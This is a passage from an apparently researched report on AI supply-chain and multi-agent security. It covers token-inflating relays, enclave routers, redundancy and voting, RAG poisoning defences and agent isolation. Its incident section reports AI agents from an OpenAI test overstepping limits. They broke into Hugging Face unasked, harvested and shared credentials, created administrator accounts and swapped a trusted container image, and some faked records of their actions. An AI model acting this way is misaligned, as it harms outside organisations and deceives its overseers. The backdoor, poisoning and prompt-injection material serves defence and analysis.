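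Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one short question, the official count was 36 tokens and two relays reported 4,416. Account balances at one of the five showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. The relays may have been adding hidden instructions to each request or inflating the count. Accidental faults can also raise bills. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions broke a discount for repeated text, and some customers' daily spending doubled or tripled while the answers stayed correct.

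Seven of the ten cheapest relays differed measurably in accuracy from the official version of at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. With only 20 relays, the gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The test could also miss a relay that secretly used a cheaper model. In simulations where a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers came from the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged a difference only 4 percent of the time.

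### Routers in attested hardware

Testing can't rule out tampering that activates only on a trigger, so Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read the messages. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates even from the machine's owner. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement that includes a digital fingerprint of the code in the enclave. A small program on the customer's side compares this fingerprint with that of code someone has inspected, and sends the prompt only if the two match. The enclave passes messages on unchanged, to destinations fixed in its code. Billing and the choice of account stay on the operator's ordinary machine, which never receives the text.

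The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting an action, substituting a malicious package, tampering only after a trigger, and searching messages for secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. With AEGIS, the router added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, about 2 of which came from the protection itself. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, while a call to a model takes about a second. AEGIS doesn't require providers to change anything. Liu and colleagues suggested that providers sign their replies, but found no major provider that did. Signing would reveal tampering but wouldn't stop a router from copying secrets.

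An attestation proves which code is running but not that it is safe, so somebody still has to inspect the code. The part that handles messages is only 851 lines long, which makes inspection easier. In a small trial with ten planted faults, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of each piece of a reply, and earlier research has reconstructed text from this kind of information. The design doesn't protect against physical attacks on the processor or attacks that infer secrets from its activity. It also works only if the operator adopts it, which an operator who profits from tampering won't do.

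AEGIS would have only partly protected against an attack like October's. The provider keys stay on the operator's ordinary machine, which passes them to the enclave, so malware on that machine could still steal them. Xie and colleagues mention encrypting the keys for the enclave as a possible extension. Customers who don't check each new version themselves may also accept any version signed with a key they trust. An attacker who controlled the official release process, as the LiteLLM attacker did, could send them a tampered enclave with a valid signature.

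## The Hugging Face break-in and outages at shared providers

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the test. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the break-in an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

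Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The test launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared server that supplied software packages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using this improvised message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined quickly.

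The package server was therefore a hub for the agents, and some agents became hubs too. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. These shares are less certain than the head counts because the investigators had to sort more than 70,000 messages and files with AI tools that were often unreliable.

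### What the agents reached and what they changed

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated July 9 to 13. The agents spent the first two days outside the company's systems, entered them on July 11 and lost access on July 13. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected to the test.

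Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this number describes customer content, not the whole intrusion. Getting into a system, having permission to change it, and changing it are three different things. The table combines the two companies' findings.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents could do | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Read five | None reported in the five |
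| Dataset-processing servers | Run commands on 41 worker processes | Attack tools, which led the company to rebuild the affected machines |
| Internal database | Read it | None |
| Private source code | Download four repositories and write to some code | One draft change, never merged |
| Published packages and container images | Get write access to the code behind them | None |
| Public models and Spaces | No access reported | None |

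OpenAI and Hugging Face give slightly different accounts of what happened to the source code, though by both accounts no altered code reached users. According to OpenAI, the agents changed a private repository on July 13 and proposed merging the change, which triggered an automatic test run, but the change never went into a release. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. Both could be true if the review covered only what remained after the agents' branch was deleted.

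Hugging Face and OpenAI also differ on how much control the agents gained. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, one stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers) because someone had mistakenly added it to a group with unrestricted permissions. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one cluster and a foothold in another. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one object containing 136 keys.

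### How Hugging Face checked for tampering

Hugging Face compared the digital fingerprints of its published packages and container images with the expected ones, and they matched. This is strong evidence against tampering, as long as the intruder could not also change the list of expected fingerprints.

Hosted models are harder to check in this way because their owners may replace the files at any time. If an intruder uses an owner's stolen credentials to upload a new version, the fingerprint changes as it would after an honest update, and the owner may be the only person who can tell the difference. On July 10 one of the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face, and posted the credentials for the other agents. OpenAI reports that agents used exposed accounts to create repositories and publish datasets, but does not report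 that they altered anyone's model.

The agents also had little reason to alter a public model. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and a corrupted public model would not have helped with that. But their investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in, so they don't confirm that the models were untouched. Hugging Face had help from outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI had help from the security company CrowdStrike. At the end of July, noze noted that no independent forensic analysis had yet confirmed Hugging Face's findings. The best support for them is that Hugging Face and OpenAI mostly agree, even though they had different logs and different reasons to be embarrassed.

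Some of the evidence came from the attackers. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked the record of some of their actions, though only in small tests. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends rebuilding systems from copies known to be good instead of relying on a reconstruction of the attack that may be wrong. Hugging Face rebuilt its systems this way and also reconstructed the attack. It first tried to use commercial models for the reconstruction, but they refused to process the attack data, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

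### How users found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to users on July 16, three days after it cut off the agents, in a blog post titled *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The post advised everyone to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The company was still working out whether any customers were affected, and promised to contact them directly if so. It gave a fuller answer on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and corrected some details on July 30.

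OpenAI, one of the customers who read the first notice, asked Hugging Face on July 17 whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Until this exchange, each company had been investigating its own part of the same event. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

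### If a popular model file had changed

Neither company found an altered public model, so the rest of this subsection is inference. Suppose an intruder had replaced the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for the two and a half days the agents were inside. Hugging Face's public counter covers roughly the previous 30 days, so the model's July figure of 255.4 million downloads works out to about 8.5 million a day, or about 21 million during the break-in.

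The number of victims would be far smaller, because many of these downloads are automatic repeats. Programs that request a fixed version would also have kept receiving the old file, but many programs don't request one. Hive Security explains that a single line of code can download a model's parameters and settings, and that this line fetches the latest version unless the developer specifies one.

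People might soon have noticed a clumsy change, because search results would have worsened wherever new embeddings no longer matched the stored ones. A backdoor that acted only on a trigger would have been harder to notice.

Restoring the original file would have protected anyone who downloaded it afterward, but not servers that already had the altered copy or models that developers had fine-tuned from it. Repackagers might also have converted the altered file to another format, which changes its fingerprint, so a search for the original fingerprint of the altered file would miss the converted copies. Hugging Face would have had to tell users which hours were affected, and users would have had to know when they last downloaded the model and what they had made from it.

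### Two outages

Early on October 20, 2025, US Eastern time, a database service at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, became unreachable in the northern Virginia region for almost three hours. Amazon traced the fault to two automatic processes that interfered with each other while updating the service's network address and left the address record empty. Many products that depended on that region stopped working, including the AI search engine Perplexity.

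After the address was restored, the system that manages Amazon's rented servers still had such a large backlog that requests expired before it could process them. Customers could not start new servers normally until about 14 hours after the first fault.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began returning errors at 11:20 UTC on November 18, 2025. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used by its filter for automated traffic. The file then exceeded a built-in limit, and the software crashed. Many people could not open ChatGPT or Claude. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

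Users noticed both outages within minutes. The cause was less obvious, and Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a large attack. Once service returned, an application that had only lost its connection could continue with the same models and documents. It had missed some requests, but its operators didn't have to look for corrupted answers or replace stolen keys.

A substitute helps during an outage only if it doesn't depend on the same failed part. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning could run into the same Cloudflare error. Some customers who wanted to route their traffic around Cloudflare couldn't log in to its control panel, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was also down. During a compromise, even an independent substitute helps less, because switching to another model library would stop new downloads of a corrupted file but wouldn't remove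 the copies already in use.

Amazon's backlog was an overload within one company, whereas in the overload cascades of network theory, traffic moves from a failed part of the network to other parts and overloads them. This may have happened on June 4, 2024, when Claude and Perplexity had problems on the same morning as ChatGPT. Reporters wondered whether displaced ChatGPT users had overloaded the other two. The timing is consistent with that explanation but also with separate faults, and only the companies' traffic records could show which is correct.

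### A compromised server that also failed

OpenAI's package server had both a compromise and an outage, so the two can be compared more directly. On June 26, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents in an earlier run of the same test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

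The agents kept control for eight days. While the server was still working, it triggered one alert, which staff set aside. Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic overloaded the server and it went down. The outage triggered another alert, and this time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline for investigation on July 5. The agents might have kept control longer if they had sent less traffic.

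OpenAI blocked the flaw, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed its security tests on July 7. Within two days, agents had used other flaws in the same software to reach the internet, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also replaced a trusted container image in the server's cache with their own under the same name. The replacement could have reached many programs, because any program that asked for the original could have received and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

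On July 19, agents based on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the cache. With these keys they could issue themselves new administrator credentials, so they didn't have to repeat the original theft. The next day, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed the server from that research environment.

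On July 25, as a similar precaution, the company stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack, along with the models derived from it.

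## Redundant and diverse components

Spare components help during outages, but they limit an attacker only when the application compares their outputs and no single output can decide the result. The usual method is a majority vote, and how well it works depends on how often the components are wrong at the same time.

### The voting calculation

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

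3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent.

Now suppose that one of those five percentage points comes from a cause that all three models share, such as a gap in their training data. In that 1 percent of cases, the vote is unanimous and wrong. In the other 99 percent, each model errs independently about 4.04 percent of the time, which keeps its total error at 5 percent, and the majority is wrong about 0.48 percent of the time. Overall, the vote is wrong in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0048, or about 1.5 percent, of cases.

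| Voters | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, one point in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.001% |

Adding voters cannot push the error below 1 percent, because the common cause affects them all. Going from one voter to three cuts the error by about 3.5 percentage points, and adding any number beyond that cuts it by less than another half a point. After three voters, money is better spent on finding the common cause than on adding more voters.

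The 1 percent is an average over ordinary questions, and an attacker who can choose the questions may make the vote fail far more often.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a computer takes a vote on the outputs. Redundancy had worked well for hardware, where parts wear out independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it doesn't necessarily work as well against design faults in software.

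Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. Six programs never failed in those million tests, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

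The common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom can't explain them. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all of those 37. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to some supporters of N-version programming who attacked the experiment. The researchers thought that voting might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicted.

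In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen. On the million tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different agent systems did not guarantee different mistakes. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common error was in finding the smallest circle that can contain three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

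The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they call the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful. But much of the drop comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean would be about 173 for single programs and 123 for groups.

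The published counts also imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail the same 419 tests. A group fails all 419 whenever it includes at least two of those programs, as 31 percent of groups do. A program picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of being one of the 18. Voting therefore almost eliminated the unusual faults but barely reduced the common one, as the calculation with a common cause would predict.

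*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a broader study of twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44 percent. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 percent. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, and an attacker would probably try those early.

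Testing can reveal that components fail together but can't easily rule it out. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that components fail independently when failure rates have to be extremely low. If two components each fail once in a million requests and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a trillion requests, which is too rare to check by testing.

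### Agreement when some participants may lie

If a trusted program collects every answer and counts the votes, 2*f* + 1 voters are enough to outvote *f* corrupt ones. Without a trusted counter, the voters have to exchange messages, and *The Byzantine Generals Problem* shows that there must then be at least 3*f* + 1 of them, unless they can sign their messages.

Lamport and colleagues show how four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, who tell one another what they received and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants still have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. With only three generals, one traitor can defeat the others by creating a tie. The same tie can occur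 when 3*f* generals include *f* traitors, because the generals can form three equal blocs, one made up entirely of traitors.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because they let a lieutenant prove what the commander ordered, though not that the order was a good one.

The guarantee of Byzantine fault tolerance holds only if at most *f* participants are faulty, and a shared base model can break that assumption. Seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones, but if five of them run on descendants of the same backdoored model, a single compromise makes all five faulty. *f* must therefore be at least as large as the number of participants that one cause can corrupt.

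*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this argument about language models that approve changes to computer systems. It proposes estimating how often each pair of models fails together and requiring a mix of model families. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the number of compromised agents can grow while a system is running, as a jailbreak spreads or a supplier's compromise takes effect. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the limit to each agent's faulty neighbours instead of the total number of faulty agents. That suits networks in which agents talk to only a few others, but the compromise of a popular base model could easily push the number of faulty neighbours over this limit too.

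Some designs don't account for compromised agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses 2*f* + 1 agents on the grounds that model errors are "incorrect but not adversarial". That may be reasonable for independent, accidental errors, but it doesn't protect against a compromise.

Experiments with live models have produced conflicting results. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer one number over another, and found that a single malicious agent was enough to prevent agreement. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents solving maths problems kept performing well with six of seven participants malicious. The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflict. An honest agent can check a maths answer by working it out, so it doesn't need an honest majority, whereas an agent choosing an arbitrary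 number can rely only on the others' messages. The second result therefore doesn't disprove the theorem, and it gives little reassurance about tasks where agents can't check the facts themselves.

Voters also need good input. Lamport and colleagues note that agreement can ensure that every processor uses the same reading from a faulty sensor, but can't make the reading correct. They recommend using several sensors for an important input. In an AI pipeline, three unrelated models that all read one poisoned index may agree on a false answer.

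### Answering from each document separately

A system can also take a vote across retrieved documents. Without some protection, bad documents can make its answers much less accurate. *RAGStress* (2026) found that factual errors and contradictions in retrieved documents lowered accuracy by 10 to 71 percentage points, and that several systems did worse than with no documents.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, an early defence that can provably limit the effect of corrupted passages. In one version, a language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately. A program extracts keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each one and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

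Suppose there are ten passages, an attacker wrote one of them, and a keyword must appear in two answers to survive. The planted passage can add only one to any keyword's count, so a false answer that no honest passage supports drops out. A keyword with at least two honest mentions always survives, so the attacker can influence only keywords with exactly one. If there aren't too many of these, a program can try every combination and check whether the final answer is always right. If it is, the question is certified, meaning that nothing the attacker could write in that passage would make the answer wrong.

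With one corrupted passage in ten and the small model Mistral-7B, this version certified 38 percent of the questions in one set and 26 percent in another. On the first set, its accuracy without an attack was 71 percent, slightly better than the undefended system's 69 percent. The defense reduced quality more for longer answers. For short biographies, the average quality score without an attack fell from 78.4 to 64.8, because a list of keywords loses much of what the passages contained.

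The guarantee covers only a few corrupted passages. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, such designs only halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, probably because that attack plants several passages for each question.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead of keywords. It also answers from each document separately, then uses a second model to check the answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favour of documents that the search engine ranked higher. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the second model is accurate enough, the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

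The theorem requires the second model to be highly accurate. With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the model must wrongly flag a contradiction between two honest answers no more than about 3 percent of the time. The model used in the paper scores about 91 percent on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different, but the scores suggest that the formal guarantee may often not apply.

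*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes small groups of retrieved texts and looks for a group whose embedding is close to those of more than half the groups. If most groups contain no poisoned text, its theorem limits how far poisoned text can shift the combined embedding, but it does not guarantee the answer. When ten texts are grouped in pairs, two poisoned texts leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. In a test with 20 percent of the texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time and accuracy was 71 percent.

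The loss in accuracy can be small. In one test without an attack, *RAGSentinel* (2026) matched the undefended system's accuracy of 82 percent. In a separate test, it reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 38 to 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for RobustRAG.

All such methods favour whatever most documents say, a weakness that average accuracy can hide. If an insurer changes its flood rules and one new document contradicts nine old ones, a majority filter may throw out the only correct document.

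### Medians, trimmed averages and the combiner

Numbers are easier to combine than text. Suppose five models estimate the cost of a repair, and an attacker controls one of them. The other four estimates are $900, $950, $1,000 and $1,050. If the attacker submits $1 million, the average is $200,780, but the median, the middle value, is $1,000. The median stays between $950 and $1,000 whatever number the attacker chooses. So does a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

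The trimmed average and the median differ when the attacker controls two of the five models. Dropping one value from each end may leave a corrupt value in the average, so the designer would have to drop two from each end, which leaves only the median. With three honest models, the median always lies within the range of the honest answers, but if those answers vary widely, the attacker can still move the result a long way within it.

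Each of these methods relies on a program, the combiner, to produce the final result. An attacker who controls the combiner doesn't need to corrupt any voters. Suppose the 5 percent in the first calculation is each supplier's chance of compromise, and one percentage point of it again comes from a cause they all share. With three suppliers and a combiner that can't be compromised, the attacker gains control about 1.5 percent of the time. If the combiner has more than about a 3.6 percent chance of compromise, the attacker is more likely to gain control than with one supplier and no vote.

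A short program that counts matching answers is fairly easy to protect, but a language model that reads the answers and picks the best one is harder, because a corrupt answer can contain instructions aimed at the model. ReliabilityRAG's contradiction model has a related weakness, since a trick that fools it once may fool it in every comparison. Applications can avoid sharing a combiner if each one counts the votes itself, but if they all use the same software package to count, a compromise of that package could corrupt every application's count.

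### One strong supplier or several weaker ones

Voting should also be compared with buying one better component. In the next table, a well-defended supplier has a 0.5 percent chance of compromise, weaker suppliers have a 5 percent chance each, and the combiner is perfect. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can corrupt the result |
|---|---|
| One strong supplier | 0.5% |
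| Three weaker suppliers, majority vote, independent | 0.7% |
| Three weaker suppliers, majority vote, one point in common | 1.5% |
| One weaker supplier | 5% |
| Three weaker suppliers, with the application switching among them | 14.3% |

In this case, the strong supplier is safer than a vote among the weaker ones, even when the weaker ones are independent. The vote would be safer if each weaker supplier's chance of compromise fell below about 4 percent. Switching among several weaker suppliers is the worst choice. Knight and Leveson noted that adding hardware components can also lower reliability, because more parts can fail.

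The coding experiments give some support to choosing quality over variety. In the replication by Ron and colleagues, 48 programs passed a 200-test screen. All 11 of those from OpenAI's Codex then passed the million tests, so any one of them would have done better than many of the voting groups. But nobody could have identified them as better from the screen, since all 48 had passed it. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of five programs from one model were fully correct 94 percent of the time, against 91 percent for groups from different models, even though the single-model groups gained less from voting. The likely reason is that good models produced more of the usable programs and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

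These results cover accidental faults and leave out the main objection to relying on one supplier, which is that all its customers can be compromised at once. If one strong supplier serves six applications, an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of reaching all six. If each application has its own weaker supplier, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised is about 26 percent, but the chance of losing all six applications at once is about one in 64 million if the compromises are independent. On average, the strong supplier exposes 0.03 applications and the weaker ones expose 0.3.

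A single company that can recover all six applications has good reason to choose the strong supplier. A regulator responsible for thousands of companies may care more about the rare case in which everything fails on the same day. A supplier with thousands of customers is also a more attractive target, so its chance of compromise may rise above 0.5 percent.

### Adding a second supplier to the six applications

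In the earlier example, six applications use one gateway, and four of them run on adapted copies of one base model. The ways to add a second gateway or base model differ greatly in their effect on a compromise's reach.

| Change | Applications that each supplier can corrupt | If one supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| A second gateway as a fallback for all six | 6 and 6 | All six continue |
| Three applications on each gateway | 3 and 3 | Three stop |
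| Every request goes through both gateways, and the application acts only if the replies agree | 0 and 0 | All six stop |
| Two of the four adapted models move to an unrelated base | 2 and 2 | The adapted copies keep running |
| The same two move to a base distilled from the first | Up to 4, and 2 | The adapted copies keep running |

The fallback gateway only adds an entry point. If each gateway has an independent 5 percent chance of compromise, the chance that an attacker can reach all six applications rises from 5 percent to almost 10 percent. Dividing the applications evenly between the gateways limits each gateway to three. The average number of exposed applications is then the same as with one gateway, but an attacker has to compromise both gateways to reach all six.

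Requiring agreement gives the best protection against altered replies but has three drawbacks. It doubles the number of model calls. It works only for outputs that should match exactly, such as a payment amount or a command, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. And both gateways still read every message, so an attacker can steal secrets by compromising either one.

Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two base models are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI components may share, including training data, a common ancestor, and tools and prompts. Changing the vendor addresses a shared training procedure, but only partly addresses shared ancestry.

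Ghanem proposes directly measuring how independent a checking model is from the model whose work it checks. The measure is the share of the first model's own flaws that the checker misses, divided by the share it misses among flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the checker misses 30 percent of the first model's flaws and 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 3, and it is a poor choice for checking that model.

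A second copy of the document index helps during an outage, but if it updates automatically from the first, it will soon contain the same planted passage. Separate indexes limit how many applications the passage reaches if each application reads only the index it needs. If two of the five applications need only staff policies and the other three need only insurance rules, a passage planted in one index reaches two or three applications instead of five.

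The table also treats the two gateways as unrelated. If both makers run the security scanner from the original example before each release, an attacker who controls the scanner may be able to alter both gateways. Their replies would then match, and all six applications would act on them.

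## Isolation, narrow permissions and checks between components

A firm can also keep its existing components and limit what each one can do to the others. This needs no second supplier, but each measure works against only some of the four routes by which damage spreads: inheritance, outputs that become inputs, shared vulnerabilities and stolen credentials.

### Keys that do less and expire sooner

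Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. They multiply the chance that an agent acts harmfully by the severity of the harm and by the "blast radius", meaning how much the action can affect. Narrow permissions reduce the blast radius. An assistant that answers questions about insurance policies only needs to read one index and call one model, so it can work without the key that another department's agent uses to issue refunds.

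These measures are mainly meant to limit how far a compromise can spread through stolen credentials. Each application gets its own key, which permits one kind of action and expires within hours. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, one-hour keys stolen at the start would have expired before investigators saw the intruder trying Amazon credentials. But malware on a machine that was still infected could have collected each new key, so short lifetimes help most after the owner has cleaned the machine.

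Somebody has to run the identity system, which checks who is making each request and issues the keys. If it fails, every application soon stops working too. Permissions that are too narrow also block legitimate tasks that nobody foresaw. Asking a person to approve each exception is a poor remedy. *APPA* (2026), which proposes another control system for agents, notes that compulsory approvals make agents less useful and tire the people who give them.

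Permissions can also limit the damage from an inherited flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares what the same hidden backdoor could do in different set-ups. In a chat program without tools, it can manipulate text or get a user to disclose something. In a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace with no way to send messages out, an agent can destroy only what is inside, and the operator can restore that from a saved copy. In a network of agents, all the backdoor's routes to wider damage may stay open unless controls outside the model block them.

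Sandboxes have limits too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Thinker to Society* that a sandbox running real code gives weaker protection against flaws in the operating system's core. A simulated sandbox avoids this, but they report that simulated database operations behave differently from real ones 15 to 30 percent of the time.

### Compartments for data and agents

Compartments restrict what information can pass between parts of a system. Separate indexes do this for documents. Agents' saved memories also need compartments, because one agent can store a poisoned note that another later reads. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes IsolateGPT, a design that keeps each application's context separate and controls what passes between applications.

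*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and sorts it by the boundary that fails first. The boundaries lie between the agent and its user, its tools, its actions, other agents and the outside world. Information that crosses a boundary breaks isolation only if it gains more trust, authority, capability or access to stored data than the boundary allows. For example, an agent may read a web page as a source of facts, but the page breaks isolation if the agent obeys instructions in it.

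The survey found fairly mature tests for attacks through users and outside content. It found less systematic work on isolating agents from one another and on recovering after an attacker has corrupted stored data, which are the two gaps that matter most for the spread of a compromise.

Network theory gives some support for compartments. A modular network is made up of groups, or modules, with many links inside them and few between them. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) simulated cascades on a ring of modules, each linked to the two nearest modules on either side. When less than a fifth of a module's links went to each of these neighbours, no cascade took over the whole network.

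The same barriers also slow useful information. In a model with two communities, *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (2019) found that adding links between them made cascades faster, but only up to a point. *Robustness and modular structure in networks* (Bagrow, Lehmann and Ahn, 2011) showed that overlapping modules can lose contact with one another well before the network itself breaks into disconnected pieces. A firm whose agent groups need to work together could therefore lose that cooperation after fairly few failures.

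Separating language-model agents into groups can even make matters worse. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) had agents play games in which selfish or crowded choices hurt everyone. A network of two groups joined by a bottleneck did worst, although theory predicted that tight groups would protect cooperation. The agents tended to copy the prevailing behaviour around them, which was harmful, and a well-mixed network averaged it out. Separation protects a clean group from trouble that starts elsewhere, but if every group has inherited the same flaw, it may only keep out corrections.

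### When accuracy and containment conflict

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can be both accurate and safe. In their example, 32 agents each answer a question correctly 65 percent of the time. Each agent then takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours'. If the errors are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90 percent of the time.

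Now let one agent hold a false claim, and suppose it exposes each neighbour to the claim 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability *q*, the first agent passes it on to about

*q* × 0.12 × (number of neighbours)

others. The claim multiplies if this exceeds 1. With *q* at one third and 16 neighbours, the result is 0.64, and the claim dies out. Any number of neighbours from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. With *q* at two thirds, 16 neighbours already give 1.28, so no network of this kind is both accurate enough and safe.

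The conflict depends on how agents divide their attention among their neighbours. If each agent can send only a fixed total amount, each neighbour receives less as neighbours are added, and the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. Capping each agent's total output may therefore achieve more than removing links.

In a small test with six copies of the model grok-4.3, a false claim spread directly to 0.67 other agents on average when each agent had two neighbours, and to 1.67 when each had five. The share of exposed agents that adopted the claim was one third in both cases, as assumed in the model of spread. The test didn't measure whether more links made the agents more accurate.

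Sparse links also delay agreement, but a moderate number of links removes most of the delay. In one set of simulations by Passaro and colleagues, agents with four neighbours took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree on a word as agents who could all meet. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long.

### Keeping retrieved text from choosing actions

Compartments still have to let some information through. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, tries to keep the system from treating this information as instructions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the flood rules and email the summary to a colleague.

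1. A privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the rules, summarise them, send the result to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the retrieved passages and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks those labels against the firm's policies before each tool call.

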